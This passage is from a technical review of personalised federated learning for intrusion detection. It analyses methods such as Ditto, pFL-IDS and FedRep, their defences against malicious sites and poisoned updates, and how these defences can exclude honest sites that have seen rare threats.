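where $L_i$ is the error on the site's own data and $w^*$ is the best shared model. At $\lambda = 0$, the site trains alone. A rare-threat site then keeps everything it knows about its threat but learns nothing from the others. When $\lambda$ is very large, the personal model is a copy of the shared one, so a site whose updates the server has excluded gets a detector without its own knowledge.

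The worm example shows what happens in between. Suppose the best value of the worm parameter is 1 for the infected site, and a robust rule has left it at 0 in the shared model. If the site's error is $\frac{c}{2}(v-1)^2$, the personal model settles at

$$v = \frac{c}{c+\lambda} .$$

For $c = 1$, this is 0.91 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.5 at $\lambda = 1$. But $c$ is smaller when the worm accounts for only a few of the site's records. For $c = 0.1$, the values are 0.5 and 0.09, so at $\lambda = 1$ the site loses most of what it learned. Li and colleagues let each site choose $\lambda$ by its accuracy on a few of its own records, but a rare threat would hardly affect that accuracy.

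They also derived the best $\lambda$ for a simplified problem in which each site estimates one number from $m$ noisy records:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\cdot\frac{n}{n\tau^2 + \frac{f}{n-1}\,(\tau_a^2-\tau^2)} .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true numbers at honest sites, and $\tau_a^2$ is the variance at the $f$ malicious ones. Sites should rely less on the shared model when they have more data, differ more from each other or face stronger attacks. If one of ten sites is malicious and its number varies ten times as widely as an honest site's, $\lambda^*$ roughly halves. This $\lambda^*$ is the best value for honest sites on average, but a rare-threat site lies far from the others, so a smaller $\lambda$ would suit it better.

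The table gives average accuracy at honest sites on handwritten characters:

| Attack | Shared model | Each site alone | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 62.8% | 83.4% |
| 20% of sites train on random labels | 77.3% | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| 80% of sites train on random labels | 57.4% | 60.7% | 67.2% |
| 20% of sites send enlarged malicious updates | 31.4% | 62.0% | 61.3% |

In the last row, Ditto did no better than sites training alone. Personalisation limited the damage, but sites no longer gained anything by joining. Defending the shared model can restore some of that benefit. When a tenth of the sites sent enlarged updates, limiting the length of updates raised Ditto's accuracy from 69.5 to 81.3 per cent. The tests assumed that sites could tell whether an attack was strong and used this to decide which values of $\lambda$ to try. Li and colleagues left backdoors to future work.

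### A loss that balances the classes

Thein, Shiraishi and Morii (2024), in *Personalized federated learning-based intrusion detection system*, combined personalised training with a check for malicious sites. In their system, pFL-IDS, each site trains a network with a feature extractor, which turns a traffic record into a short list of useful numbers, and two classifiers, or heads, which use those numbers to label the record. The sites add a second loss to the usual one:

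$$\ell = -\log \frac{\alpha_y\, e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_c \alpha_c\, e^{f_c(x)}} ,$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$, $\alpha_c$ is the share of that class in the current batch, and $y$ is the record's label.

If 95 per cent of a batch is normal traffic, the formula multiplies the odds of "normal" over "attack" by 19, so the network has to learn higher scores for attacks to compensate. If the batch contains no attacks, the loss is zero whatever the scores, so unlike the usual loss, it doesn't push the network towards labelling everything as normal.

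This balancing is done by label, and pFL-IDS has only two labels, "attack" and "normal". If a site had a few records of a new worm among thousands of a common attack, the worm would get no extra weight, because both are labeled "attack".

Despite its name, pFL-IDS averages the whole local models into one, and Thein and colleagues tested that combined detector on a common test set. If the server excludes a site, that site would start the next round from a model without its contribution. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) describes a design that comes closer to giving each site its own detector. It trains a personal head with the same kind of balanced loss, and a separate global head contributes to the shared model.

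### Comparing sites with a clean centroid

The server in pFL-IDS checks the last layer of every model as follows.

1. It averages all the local models into a preliminary shared model.
2. It subtracts each site's model from the previous shared model and computes the cosine $a_i$ between this difference and the preliminary model. Thein and colleagues assume that a successful attack pulls the average towards the attackers, so a high cosine is suspicious. Sites with a negative cosine count as clean for now.
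3. It reduces the models to fewer dimensions, takes the median of the clean group as a centroid, and computes the cosine $b_i$ between each site's difference and this centroid.
4. It gives site $i$ a weight of 1 if $b_i \ge a_i$ and 0 otherwise. (The printed algorithm subtracts the two cosines in the opposite order, which would reject the clean sites, so the paper's text is probably right.)

Step 2 treats a site as suspect if it resembles the average, which is the opposite of Krum's approach. Step 3 partly brings back the outlier problem. If only one site in the clean group has seen a worm, the median leaves out most of what that site has learned. If the site's difference is almost at right angles to both the preliminary model and the centroid, a small gap between $a_i$ and $b_i$ decides its weight. The site gets full weight if $a_i$ is 0.01 and $b_i$ is 0.02, and none if the values are swapped.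 Thein and colleagues did not report how many honest sites the check rejected.

### Missed attacks when nobody was attacking

The evaluation of pFL-IDS used 170,000 records from N-BaIoT, divided among 20 sites. In one split, ten sites had only normal traffic. The other ten had attack traffic, though the paper is inconsistent about whether they also had normal traffic. The baselines included FL-Defender, an earlier defence that also compares last layers with a centroid.

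The first two columns of figures are for runs without attackers, and the last two give accuracy when six sites flipped labels. The share of attacks detected is calculated here from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

| Rule | Accuracy, no attackers | Attacks detected, no attackers | Accuracy, attacks relabelled as normal | Accuracy, normal traffic relabelled as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 97.9% | 97% | 76.1% | 95.7% |
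| Median | 74.5% | 46% | 52.9% | 85.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 78.1% | 54% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 77.8% | 53% | 63.7% | 86.5% |
| FL-Defender | 52.9% | 0% | 52.9% | 81.9% |
| pFL-IDS | 98.7% | 99% | 98.9% | 98.9% |

A detector that lets everything through scores 52.9 per cent here. Even with no malicious sites, the median missed more than half of the attacks and FL-Defender missed all of them. Thein and colleagues explain that FL-Defender misclassified sites with attack traffic as malicious and reduced their influence, so the shared model learned almost nothing about attacks.

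The median did better when six sites falsely labelled normal traffic as attacks. Those sites probably pushed the model in the same direction as the honest sites with attack traffic, and together there were enough of them to shift the median.

When there were no attackers, plain averaging came within one percentage point of pFL-IDS, so most of pFL-IDS's lead over the robust rules in those runs came from keeping useful updates that those rules discarded. The tests did not separate the effects of the balanced loss and the check, so either or both could explain the lead under attack. Thein and colleagues also put Multi-Krum at a disadvantage by setting it for five attackers when there were six.

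On a Dirichlet split ($\alpha = 0.1$), the results were less one-sided. Without attackers, pFL-IDS was slightly less accurate than averaging, at 98.2 against 99.1 per cent. Under five attacks, it scored between 95.1 and 96.5 per cent. At least one other method beat it under four of the five, but each of those methods failed badly under at least one other attack. With eight malicious sites, one of the attacks defeated pFL-IDS too.

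None of these splits had a lone rare-threat site.

### A reputation threshold in a Lisbon thesis

*Robust Context-Aware Intrusion Detection Systems through Personalised Federated Learning* (Fernandes, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Lisbon, tests personalisation in a federation without a permanent server. The 25 sites elect five sites to combine the others' models, and hold a new election after 20 rounds of training. Each site keeps its own head and retrains the layers below it. The data come from Kitsune, a dataset of nine attacks on networks of cameras and other connected devices.

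With normal traffic and all nine attacks, average accuracy reached about 80 per cent after 200 rounds. Without personalisation, accuracy averaged about 70 per cent and varied more between sites. Fernandes does not report recall for individual attacks.

A site's reputation $R_t$ depends on the accuracy $A_t$ of its model:

$$R_t = 0.9\,R_{t-1} + 0.1\,A_t .$$

pFL-IDS excludes sites with a reputation of 0.6 or less from training until the next reorganisation. A site whose accuracy stays below 60 per cent will eventually fall below this threshold, whether it is malicious or has unusual traffic. The published settings also conflict with the rule, because reputations start at 0.5 and every site would be excluded in the first round. Even a site with perfect accuracy would need three rounds to pass 0.6. The experiments must have handled the start differently.

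In the test of this mechanism, about five sites never trained and kept sending their initial models. Accuracy fell below 60 per cent without reputations but kept improving with them. Sites that never train are much easier to identify than sites that train on false labels. Fernandes acknowledges that a high threshold may limit how well the system recognises new attacks.

### Private heads and a shared backdoor

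Private heads do not protect sites from a backdoor in the shared layers. The best evidence comes from *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, an August 2026 study that treats honest and hostile differences between sites separately. It used simulated engine sensor readings, not security data. Four operators trained a model to predict how many cycles an engine had left and to raise an alarm when failure was near. Two operators had engines with one type of fault, and the other two had engines with two.

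Personalisation worked well for honest operators. With FedRep, they shared a feature extractor and kept their heads private, which closed about 70 per cent of the gap in prediction error between training alone and training on pooled data. FedProx closed 21 per cent, giving operators different weights closed 10 per cent, and plain averaging closed none.

For the hostile axis, one operator planted a backdoor that silenced the failure alarm when a temperature sensor showed a certain value. These are the average success rates over five runs, measured at the honest operators for the methods with private heads:

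| Method | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 94.9% |
| Private heads | 63.3% |
| Krum | 6.4% |
| Private heads, with Krum for the shared layers | 2.8% |

Private heads appeared to help a little, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 14 to 100 per cent between runs. It was lower in some runs mainly because the researchers had selected a model from early in training, before it had learned the backdoor. The honest operators' models were affected as badly as the attacker's, because every head used the same poisoned extractor.

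Adding Krum to private heads raised the prediction error under attack from 15.8 to 17.6 cycles. Operators training alone had errors of about 15 and 18 cycles on the two kinds of fleet, an average of 16.5. On these rough figures, honest operators using the combined defence may have done no better than they would have by training alone.

The two problems need different remedies, but a server may not be able to tell them apart. Krum keeps only one operator's shared layers in each round, so an honest operator with a new fault could have its layers excluded, just as a rare-threat site does.

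### What the other sites lose

If a site keeps what it learns about a rare threat in a private model, it protects only itself. A personal detector trained only on local data would not have helped the second university in CELEST detect Mirai, and the gains on rarely seen attacks in the oilfield study also depended on sharing between sites.

Defenders of personalisation reply that sites can share some layers and keep others private. *Hierarchical Personalized Federated Learning for Fine-Grained Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a version with global layers, regional layers and a personal part. These are F1 scores on a task with eight classes:

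| Method | Site's own traffic | Other sites' traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Each site alone | 99.1% | 95.3% |
| FedRep | 99.0% | 95.8% |
| Global and regional layers | 99.0% | 96.5% |
| Plain averaging | 96.7% | 98.0% |

On other sites' traffic, averaging scored 2.7 percentage points higher than local training. The layered method kept about 44 per cent of that gain and FedRep about 19 per cent, and both matched local training on a site's own traffic. The averaging baseline is slightly doubtful because its figures on other sites' traffic are identical to those for pooled training in all five measures, possibly because of a copying error.

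Shared layers may not be enough to detect an attack that only one site has seen, such as a new worm. They can help the other sites' detectors separate the worm's traffic from normal traffic, but a private head that has never trained on the worm has not learned what label to give it. The head may still raise an alarm if the worm resembles a known attack.

Sites can also share the label by exchanging prototypes, which are summaries of each class. *PROTEAN* (2025) tested a site's local model on four attack types missing from its training data, and it scored 0 per cent on all four. A shared model with prototypes from the federation scored between 77 and 100 per cent. The zero overstates the gain, because a classifier cannot name a class it has never trained on, but the local model might still have flagged some of that traffic as another attack. More importantly, an attacker could send a prototype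 of worm traffic labelled as harmless, and the other sites could not check it, which is also a problem with RADAR's scores.
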